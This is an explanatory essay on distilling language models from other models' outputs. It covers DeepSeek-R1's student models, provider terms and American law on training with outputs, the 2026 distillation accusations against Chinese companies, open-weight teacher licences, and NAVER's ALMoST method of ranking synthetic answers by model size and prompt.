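### What students of reasoning models learn

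In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes six smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from R1, without reinforcement learning. On the first attempt, the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen base model of the same size by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. That model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems and scored 17 points lower than the fine-tuned model on a coding benchmark.

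Each AIME answer is a whole number, so presenting an answer confidently doesn't raise a model's score. The claim that distillation transfers only style is no longer true in general.

The 2023 result holds up better than this might suggest. Gudibande and colleagues found that narrow imitation works, and they thought broad imitation would need far more data than the 150 million tokens they used. If R1's samples averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, DeepSeek used 1.6 billion tokens. DeepSeek also started from better base models than the first LLaMA.

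The amount of data matters most for hard problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares R1's official students with Qwen models trained on s1K, a curated set of 1,000 reasoning examples. At 32 billion parameters, the two were close on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems (87.0% against 91.4%), and level on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On AIME, the s1K student scored 36.7% and R1's student scored 83.3%. Such a small test is noisy, and 83.3% is well above DeepSeek's own figure, but the gap is too wide to be explained by sampling noise.

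What R1's students actually acquire is less clear. One way to find out is to let a model try each problem many times. If its chance of success on one attempt is $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 256$, this is 92%. A student that has only become more reliable will beat its base model on the first attempt but lose its lead as the number of attempts grows. The lead should remain if the student has learned to solve problems that the base model could not.

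*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applies this test to R1's 7-billion-parameter student and finds that the student keeps its lead, while models trained by reinforcement learning stay within the limits of their base model. The paper attributes the student's lead to new reasoning patterns learned from R1.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, disagree about the cause. They trained their own student from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the reasoning model QwQ-32B as the teacher, and used only questions that the base model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. They reasoned that such a student could pick up the teacher's way of working but no new mathematics. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. The student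 also did worse on some of the hardest problems, and never solved seven of the 18 that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. R1's official student of the same size kept its lead, solving 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge. Their comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of knowledge, because the amount and kind of training also differed. Their student was trained on at most 30,000 examples, and R1's on 800,000 from a different teacher. The AIME gap is also only four problems out of 30. I would rely more on their finding that a student can become clearly more accurate by learning only the teacher's way of working.

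Later work supports that part. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model that normally answers directly, gained 3.6 points when its teacher was a copy of itself and 13.8 when its teacher was Olmo-3-7B-Think, a sibling that reasons at length before answering. The paper attributes most such gains to the student starting to reason before it answers. Distillation added only about 1 to 2 points to Qwen models that already had thinking mode on, except for the smallest.

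Students don't copy that habit perfectly. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, gave six kinds of reasoning problem to R1, its six students and six ordinary instruction-tuned models. The students averaged 90.0% accuracy, against 85.7% for the ordinary models. But R1 tended to write more on the problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary models and only 0.34 for the students. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students had learned to write at length without learning when length was useful.

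This is a milder version of the 2023 finding, since the students' answers did improve. It also doesn't prove that distillation removed a skill the students once had, because Hu and colleagues used instruction-tuned Qwen models to represent the students before distillation, while DeepSeek built at least some of them from models without that tuning. A model can also solve problems well even if the ones that are hard for it differ from the ones that are hard for people.

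### Technical reasons to avoid a proprietary teacher

Even a student model that gains real ability learns to reproduce its teacher's mistakes unless someone filters them out first. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher agreed with stereotypes in 10.50% of cases under neutral prompts, compared with 4.91% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models did better on privacy, leaking personal data 5.12% of the time in one test, compared with 22.36% for the instruction-tuned models. The stereotype results show that distillation can damage earlier alignment, but they don't establish that the stereotypes came from the teacher. Subtler traits might also pass to the student. *Imprinting* (2026) describes a test of whether a teacher's attitude to harm reaches a student through science answers that contain no harmful requests.

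The teacher's ability also limits what imitation alone can achieve. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained models with under a billion parameters to summarize articles. One teacher's own summaries scored 88.6 on a checklist, and its student's scored 75.1. Another teacher's scored 68.8, and its student's scored 56.9, no better than the model's before training. Developers can raise this limit by training the student further. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve R1's students substantially, but left that to others.

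A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student, which weakens the case for paying for a proprietary one. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers and students and found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than the smaller QwQ-32B did. Small models can struggle to learn from reasoning far above their own level. How to choose a teacher remains an open problem, according to *Beyond Imitation* (2026).

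Models that share a teacher may also become more alike. Gudibande and colleagues' figures on lists and tone show this in the models' style. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) examined a Llama model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier parts of a text, before and after training the model on the reasoning of one of R1's students. After training, its attention fell more on the same sentences as its teacher's. The study compared only one teacher and one student, so it can't show how similar the models on the market have become. The concern is still reasonable, because if ten developers train on ChatGPT's answers, one error can end up in ten models, and a user who checks one chatbot against another will find that they agree.

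Open-weight teachers have all these problems too, but researchers who use them don't depend on a company that can change or withdraw its model at any time. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024. Anyone can still train on the 52,000 examples that the Stanford team published, but nobody can use the teacher to generate new answers from different seed tasks, or check whether, like Alpaca, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Vicuna is harder to reproduce, because its developers never planned to release their conversations. With an open-weight teacher such as R1, a researcher can keep the model's files and run the same experiment years later.

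Outsiders can't see a proprietary model's training data or the probabilities behind its answers. Gudibande and colleagues point out that this makes some scientific questions hard to answer with imitation models. For example, researchers can't use a model trained on ChatGPT's outputs to learn how much human feedback a model needs before it refuses dangerous requests, because the imitation model's refusals depend on an unknown amount of feedback that OpenAI collected.

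## Contracts and law on training with a proprietary model's outputs

The Stanford team limited Alpaca to academic research partly because OpenAI's terms restricted training on its models' outputs. By late 2026, the American and Chinese governments were arguing over this practice. The law is still unclear. Training on a proprietary model's outputs often breaches a contract, but it may not break any other rule.

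### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, forbid ChatGPT users to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The *Education Terms* contain the same clause, so the ban also applies to university subscriptions. Researchers usually generate training data through the API, which comes under the *Business Terms*. These bar using outputs to develop "any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services", with some exceptions.

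Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Google's general terms are broader and forbid "using AI-generated content from our services to develop machine learning models", whether or not the models compete with Google's. For programmers, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred only competing models as of December 2024. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, still listed that ban in its summary, *Gemini API Terms of Service*, in May 2026.

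Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, the customer owns the outputs. OpenAI transfers all its rights in them, "if any" (it may have none). Anthropic does the same, provided the customer complies with its terms. A researcher can therefore own the outputs and still have agreed not to train a model on them.

### What this means for a university or an open project

None of these clauses exempts academic or non-commercial work. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 doesn't define "compete". A study that only measures how often ChatGPT makes mistakes is safe because it develops no model. A general chatbot that anyone can download probably competes, even if a university releases it for free. For projects between these two cases, a research group has to guess or ask the provider.

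In that agreement, OpenAI lets customers train models that mainly classify or organize data, as long as they don't distribute those models. It also lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. A history department could train a model to sort scanned letters by topic, but it couldn't release that model with its paper. The ban on distribution makes the first exception much less useful to academics than to companies.

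The clauses also apply when a team uses a proprietary model only for feedback. If the team writes its own answers and asks ChatGPT which is better, the verdicts are still outputs. A reward model trained on them might be allowed as a classifier if the team keeps it private, but a chatbot trained to score well on that reward model almost certainly wouldn't be.

A group that breaks the terms can lose its account, which would also cut off its unrelated projects. The 2025 agreement also lets OpenAI claim lost profits when a customer breaks these restrictions. The agreement normally caps liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which would be under $500 for a project that paid only to generate Alpaca's data. But the cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, which would probably include generating 52,000 training examples.

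Many open projects download data that someone else generated. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that the person who generated the outputs owns them, can publish them under an open licence, and doesn't pass OpenAI's restriction on to anyone else. The 2025 agreement supports him, since it defines "Output" as only the responses to the customer's own requests. On that reading, a team that collects other people's ChatGPT conversations, as Vicuna's developers did, isn't using its own "Output". Publishing Claude's answers is riskier, because Anthropic also forbids customers to support someone else's attempt to train a competing model.

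### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, accusing DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also described Chinese developers combining synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and preference optimization, much like the published methods for aligning open models. On the same day, Google complained about a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

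Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, scores for other answers, rewrites of politically sensitive questions |
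| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the total. But some of its requests allegedly had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and so act as a reward model. If the accusation is right, DeepSeek was collecting synthetic feedback as well as answers to copy.

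Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check it. The counts also don't measure how much any model improved. Anthropic claims that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gives no measurement to support this. It uses the claim to defend export controls, which it already supported.

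The largest alleged campaign involved Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, and 28.8 million exchanges, as Stan reports in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (2026). Johnson reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that a senior White House official accused Moonshot in July of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In September, Anthropic accused Zhipu as well as Moonshot, and OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI partly linked the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

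VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot denied Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. This doesn't rebut the February accusation, because Moonshot could have collected millions of Claude's answers even if K3's improvement came from a better architecture.

Some evidence also comes from outside the American laboratories. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that firms and universities were using OpenAI's models and other American tools to build training data for Qwen and other systems. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the Straits Times article that carries the review, also reports that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents are strong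 evidence that the practice is common, but they don't establish that a particular laboratory ran the campaign Anthropic describes.

### How the two governments responded

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that crossed into such theft. Suppliers need a licence to provide certain American goods and technology to foreign organizations on the Entity List. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that four days later China called on the United States to stop politicizing technology and trade.

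In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that called industrial-scale distillation by six Chinese companies a national security threat. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Washington had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. A stronger measure, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that action against distillation would probably affect some laboratories sooner, because it disrupts training after pretraining, while limits on computing would have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

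Congress has moved more slowly. Members introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April and the BLADE Act, a Senate bill on "adversarial distillation", in August. Neither had become law by early December. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that a third bill, introduced on 22 October, would have the standards agency NIST work with industry to define a distillation attack and develop voluntary standards for preventing one.

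In early December congressional leaders cleared three bills for the annual defence package, but these concern chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will then have to persuade the new House and Senate, both of which the Democrats won in November.

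### Why the law is unsettled

In an article for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Tiwari, a law student, writes that distillation "is not obviously illegal." She examines four areas of American law and finds that none was designed for the problem.

Copyright is the weakest basis for a claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A chatbot's answer therefore has no copyright for a distiller to infringe, at least where no person shaped it creatively. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour, not its code or weights, and that copyright doesn't protect ideas, systems or methods of operation. He compares the distiller to a student who attends a professor's public lectures and then builds a shorter course from the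 notes. The comparison works for copyright, but it leaves out that the distiller had usually agreed not to build a competing model.

Trade secret claims also look weak, because a company can't easily call an answer secret after sending it to a customer. The best precedent for the laboratories is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants had a hacker collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that using a bot to take so much of it could be improper. Tiwari points out that those defendants went beyond what a public website implicitly allows, while a distiller may be a paying customer with express permission to send requests.

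That distinction helps a university with a valid account more than it would help the companies Anthropic accused. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and says the accounts were fraudulent, so it could argue that it never gave permission. It would still have to identify the trade secret, and most of Claude's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, unlike Compulife's quotes, which came from a database it already had.

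The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access to computers. Using a valid subscriber key for a forbidden purpose isn't clearly unauthorized access. The argument for a violation is stronger when someone gains access through a fraudulent account.

Contract is the most direct tool because the customer has agreed to the clause, but it binds only the customer. Someone who obtains the outputs second-hand may never have agreed to the clause, a gap that Hartford describes as a freedom and Tiwari as a flaw. Suing a company in China is also much harder than closing its account. And because OpenAI and Anthropic send most contract disputes to private arbitration, even a successful claim might produce no public ruling to guide other research groups.

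### Did the accusers do the same thing?

The American laboratories trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. Computer Weekly reports that the resulting disputes include 12 copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, a $3 billion suit by music publishers against Anthropic, and a case over more than seven million pirated books, which Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own and received no reply before publication.

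Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted text is lawful because it analyses the text for a new purpose, and that it couldn't have licensed enough text "at any price". A judge partly agreed in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), holding that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. A developer who trains on a proprietary model's outputs could make most of the same arguments. One with a paid account has also paid for each answer, whereas Anthropic did not pay for the pirated books.

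Distilling a proprietary model differs from training on books without a license in two ways. A distiller usually breaks an agreement with the laboratory, whereas an author whose book ended up in a training set never made one. The distiller's product also competes directly with the model it was trained on, while a chatbot is a poor substitute for most novels. These differences make the laboratories' complaint reasonable as a matter of contract and competition, but they don't make distillation theft, and a company that defends its own unlicensed training as fair use is in a weak position to call it that.

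Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The early imitation models make the loss of safeguards less obvious, because they learned to refuse requests quite easily from ChatGPT's outputs. But a company that collects only answers about code and tool use would get few refusals to train on, so the risk depends on which outputs the company collects and on its own safety training.

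In September 2026, Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, argued for American distillation. A practical argument for it is that if foreign companies ignore the terms and American companies obey them, the clauses mainly restrict the American ones. Tiwari, by contrast, notes that both distillation bills cover only foreign companies, and proposes a law against large-scale extraction by domestic competitors too, with room for legitimate research, interoperability testing and benchmarking. A clear research exemption might be better for universities than the present uncertainty, provided it covered releasing the model.

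### ByteDance's choice

ByteDance reportedly avoided distilling rival models. Stan cites a report by The Information that its founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers to do so in 2023. He accepted that this would slow progress, and the models of several smaller Chinese companies have since overtaken ByteDance's. As of August 2026, ByteDance was the only major Chinese laboratory that Anthropic hadn't accused of distillation.

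This is the closest thing to a commercial test of independence from proprietary teachers, but it's not a clean one, and the account comes from a single news report. ByteDance might have fallen behind for other reasons, and its rivals might have overtaken it without distillation. Press reports in late 2023 also said that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models to develop its own. Still, even with its money and engineers, ByteDance apparently expected the ban to hurt performance, and a university group has far less to spend on making up the difference.

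### Open-weight teachers

A developer can avoid most of the contractual problems by training on the outputs of an open-weight model whose licence allows it. Licences differ even between versions of the same model.

| Model | Licence | Training other models on its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Allowed, and DeepSeek expressly mentions distillation |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models of 2025 | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |
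| Qwen3 open-weight models | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba's own | Allowed, with a notice such as "Built with Qwen" if the new model is released |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Meta's own | Allowed, but a released model's name must begin with "Llama" |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Meta's own | Forbidden, except to improve Llama models |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow commercial use and require little beyond keeping the copyright and licence notices, so they suit a project that wants to release everything it makes. Meta's Llama licence has more conditions. It requires the notice "Built with Llama", the names of derived models must begin with "Llama", and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need Meta's permission to use it. Developers don't always follow these terms exactly. For example, DeepSeek named one of R1's students DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B,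 which doesn't begin with "Llama".

Developers can now train a model on the outputs of gpt-oss, an aligned open-weight model from OpenAI, without agreeing to the clause on competing models, because that clause covers OpenAI's services and not model weights run on someone else's machine. Open projects now commonly use open-weight teachers, including OLMo 3, whose developers used Qwen models to write preference pairs.

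A permissive licence doesn't show how the teacher model got its abilities. If the accusations against DeepSeek and Alibaba are true, a student of R1 or Qwen may be learning indirectly from Claude or ChatGPT. The student's developer probably faces little legal risk, having signed nothing with Anthropic or OpenAI. But a paper that describes the student as free of proprietary teachers would be making a claim that the developer can't check.

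## Ranking answers by model size and prompt: ALMoST

Using no aligned teacher at all can avoid doubts about an open-weight teacher's origins. Kim and colleagues, from the South Korean internet company NAVER and two universities, tried this in 2023 with ALMoST, short for "Aligned Language Model with Synthetic Training dataset". Base models from Meta's LLaMA family generated all the answers ALMoST learned from. LLaMA came out three months after ChatGPT, so its training text can't have contained much of ChatGPT's output.

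A base model acts as a passable assistant when its prompt begins with examples of an assistant responding to requests. Kim and colleagues gave such prompts to LLaMA models of three sizes and collected their answers to the same requests. They assumed that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt would write a better answer, which let them rank the answers without anyone reading them.

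### Evidence for the rule of thumb

The assumption comes from Anthropic's experiments in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Two researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and an assistant, about 4,600 words in total, without tuning them for any test. The team added this text, called the HHH prompt (for "helpful, honest and harmless"), to the start of the input for base models of different sizes.

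The prompt, which jareddk posted as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, describes the assistant as "humble-but-knowledgeable". In one conversation, a user asks about the Bangladeshi election of June 1996, and the assistant recommends Google or Wikipedia. When the user has no internet access, the assistant offers what it remembers and asks the user to check it. The assistant does not refuse a dangerous request in any of the 14 conversations.

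Contractors then chatted with two models at a time and picked the more helpful and honest answer. Over about 6,000 comparisons, they usually preferred the larger model. A model with 52 billion parameters beat one with 200 million 84% of the time, but beat one with 13 billion only 55% of the time. The number of examples in the prompt also made little difference. The full prompt beat a prompt with a single conversation 56% of the time at 13 billion parameters and 53% at 52 billion.

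Anthropic's researchers didn't believe that their two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the apparent tie to the contractors, who had only simple instructions and a reason to hurry. That may be right, but it doesn't help predict human preferences. ALMoST used LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, close to the range in which people preferred the larger model's answers only slightly more than half the time.

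### Five configurations and ten pairs

Kim and colleagues used Self-Instruct to expand ten prompts written by hand into 10,000 requests. Five combinations of model and prompt, labelled A to E below by assumed rank, each answered every request. B to E used conversations from Anthropic's HHH prompt, while A used three conversations that the researchers wrote themselves and called "Faithful".

The last three columns of the table come from a check the team ran afterwards. GPT-4 compared each combination's answers to LMSYS's 80 Vicuna questions with those from the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, because it tends to favour whichever answer it reads first. The three combinations without a letter appear only in this check.

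| Label | Model | Examples in the prompt | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | LLaMA 30B | 3 Faithful | 77 | 13 | 70 |
| B | LLaMA 30B | 5 HHH | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| C | LLaMA 13B | 3 HHH | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| D | LLaMA 7B | 3 HHH | 12 | 14 | 134 |
| E | LLaMA 7B | 1 HHH | 12 | 15 | 133 |
| | LLaMA 7B | 5 HHH | 15 | 17 | 128 |
| | LLaMA 7B | 3 Faithful | 52 | 14 | 94 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 3 Faithful | 59 | 19 | 82 |

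Five ranked answers make ten pairs. A's answer is the chosen one in four pairs, B's in three, C's in two and D's in one.

GPT-4's verdicts allow a rough estimate of how often this order is right. With a tie counted as half a win, A scores 83.5 out of 160 against Alpaca, or odds of 1.09 to 1. B scores 49.5, or odds of 0.45 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use, the chance that A's answer beats B's is then

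$$\frac{1.09}{1.09+0.45} \approx 0.71.$$

The same calculation for all ten pairs gives these estimates:

| Chosen | Rejected | Advantage of the chosen answer | Estimated chance that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Better examples, but fewer | 71% |
| A | C | Larger model, better examples | 85% |
| A | D | Larger model, better examples | 89% |
| A | E | Larger model, more and better examples | 89% |
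| B | C | Larger model, more examples | 70% |
| B | D | Larger model, more examples | 77% |
| B | E | Larger model, more examples | 76% |
| C | D | Larger model | 58% |
| C | E | Larger model, more examples | 58% |
| D | E | More examples | 49% |

The average is 72%, about the rate at which two of OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on InstructGPT's data. That's remarkably good for free labels, but the figure depends on GPT-4's judgments and on the assumption that results against Alpaca predict results between the LLaMA models. Accuracy also varies widely between pairs. Labels are mostly reliable when A is the chosen answer, but about as accurate as random ones for the pair that differs only in the number of examples.

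### The Faithful prompt

Of the three parts of the rule, the quality of the examples made the biggest difference. Replacing three HHH conversations with three Faithful ones raised the 7-billion-parameter model's wins from 12 to 52. Moving from 7 to 30 billion parameters with the Faithful prompt added another 25 wins. A 7-billion-parameter model with the Faithful prompt did better against Alpaca than a 30-billion-parameter model with five HHH conversations.

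The opening exchange illustrates what made these examples "better". Both prompts begin with a user asking whether it's important to add salt when making spaghetti. In the HHH version that jareddk posted, the assistant asks what the user means, explains that salt brings out flavour, and admits it doesn't know whether this matters under a sauce. It suggests boiling two small pots and tasting the difference.

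In the Faithful version, the assistant immediately answers yes and gives a numbered list of four reasons. The first three have labels, and the fourth only recommends an amount of salt, one to two tablespoons per gallon. The second reason is that salt raises the boiling point of water, which "can lead to a better al dente texture". But that much salt raises the boiling point by less than 0.2°C, which would make no difference to the pasta.

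Many people would still prefer the Faithful answer, because it is clear, complete and easy to scan. It is also longer and more confident, and it makes a claim that the humbler answer doesn't. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were less likely to notice factual errors in confident answers. ALMoST's training pairs also favor confidence, because the Faithful answer is ranked higher in every pair that includes one.

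The Faithful assistant also sounds much like ChatGPT. When the user asks for a recipe, it opens with "Certainly!" and lists ingredients and numbered steps. The paper describes these prompts as manually designed, so the resemblance isn't evidence of distillation. But anyone writing an ideal answer in the spring of 2023 had probably seen how ChatGPT would write it.

### Two filters

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are often wrong, because models sample their answers at random and even a large model sometimes gives a bad answer. They found that this noise made reward-model training unstable, so they filtered the pairs twice.

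The first filter consists of rules the team wrote after looking at the data. It discards answers that contain or begin with phrases such as "I don't know" or "well". This removes some useless answers, but "I don't know" is sometimes the honest response, so the filter also gives the reward model fewer chances to learn that admitting ignorance can be better than guessing.

The other rule concerns length. The team noticed that better answers were usually longer and that very short ones were often failures. Keeping only pairs with a longer chosen answer would have taught the reward model to prefer length, so the filter also accepts a shorter chosen answer if it isn't unusually short. With $\ell$ for length in characters, and $M$ and $S$ for the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of all five answers to the request, a pair passes if

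$$\ell_{\text{chosen}} > \ell_{\text{rejected}} \quad\text{or}\quad \ell_{\text{chosen}} > M - \tfrac{S}{2}.$$

Suppose A's answer has 400 characters, B's 300, C's 900, D's 700 and E's 100. The mean is 480 and the standard deviation about 286, so the threshold is 480 − 143, or about 337.

A's answer is above the threshold and passes against all four others, even C's, which is more than twice as long. B's answer is below the threshold, so it fails against the longer answers from C and D but passes against E's. C's and D's answers are above the threshold and pass against every answer ranked below them. Eight of the ten pairs remain.

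The rule reduces the bias towards length but can't eliminate it, because it removes only pairs in which the chosen answer is no longer than the rejected one. In this example, the chosen answer is longer in six of the ten original pairs and six of the eight that remain, so the share rises from 60% to 75%.

The second filter uses a separate reward model trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers. It keeps a synthetic pair only when this model also prefers the chosen answer.

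The two filters left 13,687 pairs. If the team formed all ten pairs for each of the 10,000 requests, about one in seven survived.

### How much the reward model learned

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these pairs with the usual loss for reward models. They then measured how often the trained model agreed with human annotators on Helpful-base, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer. The table also includes reward models trained on other data and two simple baselines.

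| Training data or rule | Pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 50.0% |
| Always choose the longer answer | none | 59.4% |
| Synthetic pairs without the heuristic filter | not reported | 55.5% |
| Synthetic pairs without the Stack Exchange filter | not reported | 63.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 25,057 | 63.7% |
| Synthetic pairs with both filters | 13,687 | 65.2% |
| Helpful-base, single-turn conversations only | 11,738 | 65.2% |
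| Helpful-base, all training data | 43,835 | 71.8% |

The most impressive result is the tie at 65.2% between a model trained on 11,738 human comparisons of the same kind as the test and one trained on slightly more pairs that no person had labelled. At the five minutes per comparison and $31 an hour assumed earlier for Llama 2, the human labels would have cost about $30,000.

Kim and colleagues also say that their model reaches 90% of the accuracy of one trained on the full human dataset. This figure understates the gap, because random guessing already gets 50%. Training on the synthetic pairs improves on guessing by 15.2 points, about 70% of the 21.8-point improvement from human data. The share falls to less than half if the baseline is instead the rule of choosing the longer answer.

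Removing the heuristic filter lowered the reward model's score by nearly ten points, leaving it below the length rule. So the size and quality of models and prompts were not enough to train a useful reward model in this experiment. Someone also had to look at the answers, notice what the bad ones had in common, and write rules to exclude them. The ablation removes the keyword rule and the length rule together, so it's unclear which mattered more.

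The Stack Exchange filter added less than two points. Without it, the synthetic pairs were about as useful as the Stack Exchange pairs alone, which are based on human votes. Kim and colleagues could have left out the filter, lost little accuracy, and made a much stronger claim of independence from human labels.

### Self-play and reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues next produced demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning by having two copies of LLaMA-30B talk to each other. One played the user, with a prompt adapted from the HHH conversations, and the other played the assistant, with the Faithful prompt. The assistant generated four candidates for each reply, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. The team calls this reward-model-guided self-play. They limited the conversations to two turns and collected about 20,000 demonstrations, which they used to fine-tune LLaMA-7B.

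A reward model that agrees with people only 65.2% of the time can still be useful for this. Suppose, to simplify, that scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The chance that the reward model picks the better of two answers is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

so an accuracy of 65.2% means a correlation of about 0.46. A perfect judge that picked the best of four answers would on average gain 1.03 standard deviations of quality over a random choice. This one would gain 0.46 times as much, or about 0.47 standard deviations, which lifts an average answer to about the 68th percentile.

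The experimental results agree with the direction of this estimate. When GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca, the one fine-tuned on guided self-play won 54.3% of the time, and one fine-tuned on self-play without the reward model won 40.0%. Without the reward model and with the HHH prompt for the assistant instead of the Faithful one, the win rate was 15.0%.

The reward model therefore added 14 points, even though its training included no comparisons between two Faithful answers. It must have learned more than how to recognise the Faithful style, but part of the gain might come from a general preference for long, detailed answers, which GPT-4 may share. The three handwritten conversations in the Faithful prompt added 25 points, more than the reward model trained on thousands of synthetic pairs.

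The comparison also suggests that selection let the small student outperform its teacher. The teacher, LLaMA-30B with the Faithful prompt, won 48% of its comparisons with Alpaca, a lower share than the 7-billion-parameter student won after training on the teacher's selected answers.

Finally, Kim and colleagues trained the student further with PPO, a stage they call reinforcement learning from synthetic feedback. The prompts were the opening requests from the self-play conversations, and the synthetic reward model scored the responses. The objective included the usual KL penalty.

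### Benchmark scores

Kim and colleagues compared ALMoST with four open models from the same period. Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Dolly-v2 was trained on demonstrations written by employees, and OpenAssistant on demonstrations written by volunteers from the web.

In the first benchmark, Static HHH, a model chooses the better of two answers to each of 221 requests. Anthropic's researchers wrote it for the same 2021 paper as the HHH prompt. Its overall score also includes a fourth category of miscellaneous questions. In the second, TruthfulQA, the model picks the true answer from several options for each of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. All the figures are percentages.

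| Model | Base model | Helpful | Harmless | Honest | Overall | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly-v2 | Pythia 7B | 69.5 | 41.4 | 45.9 | 52.0 | 24.2 |
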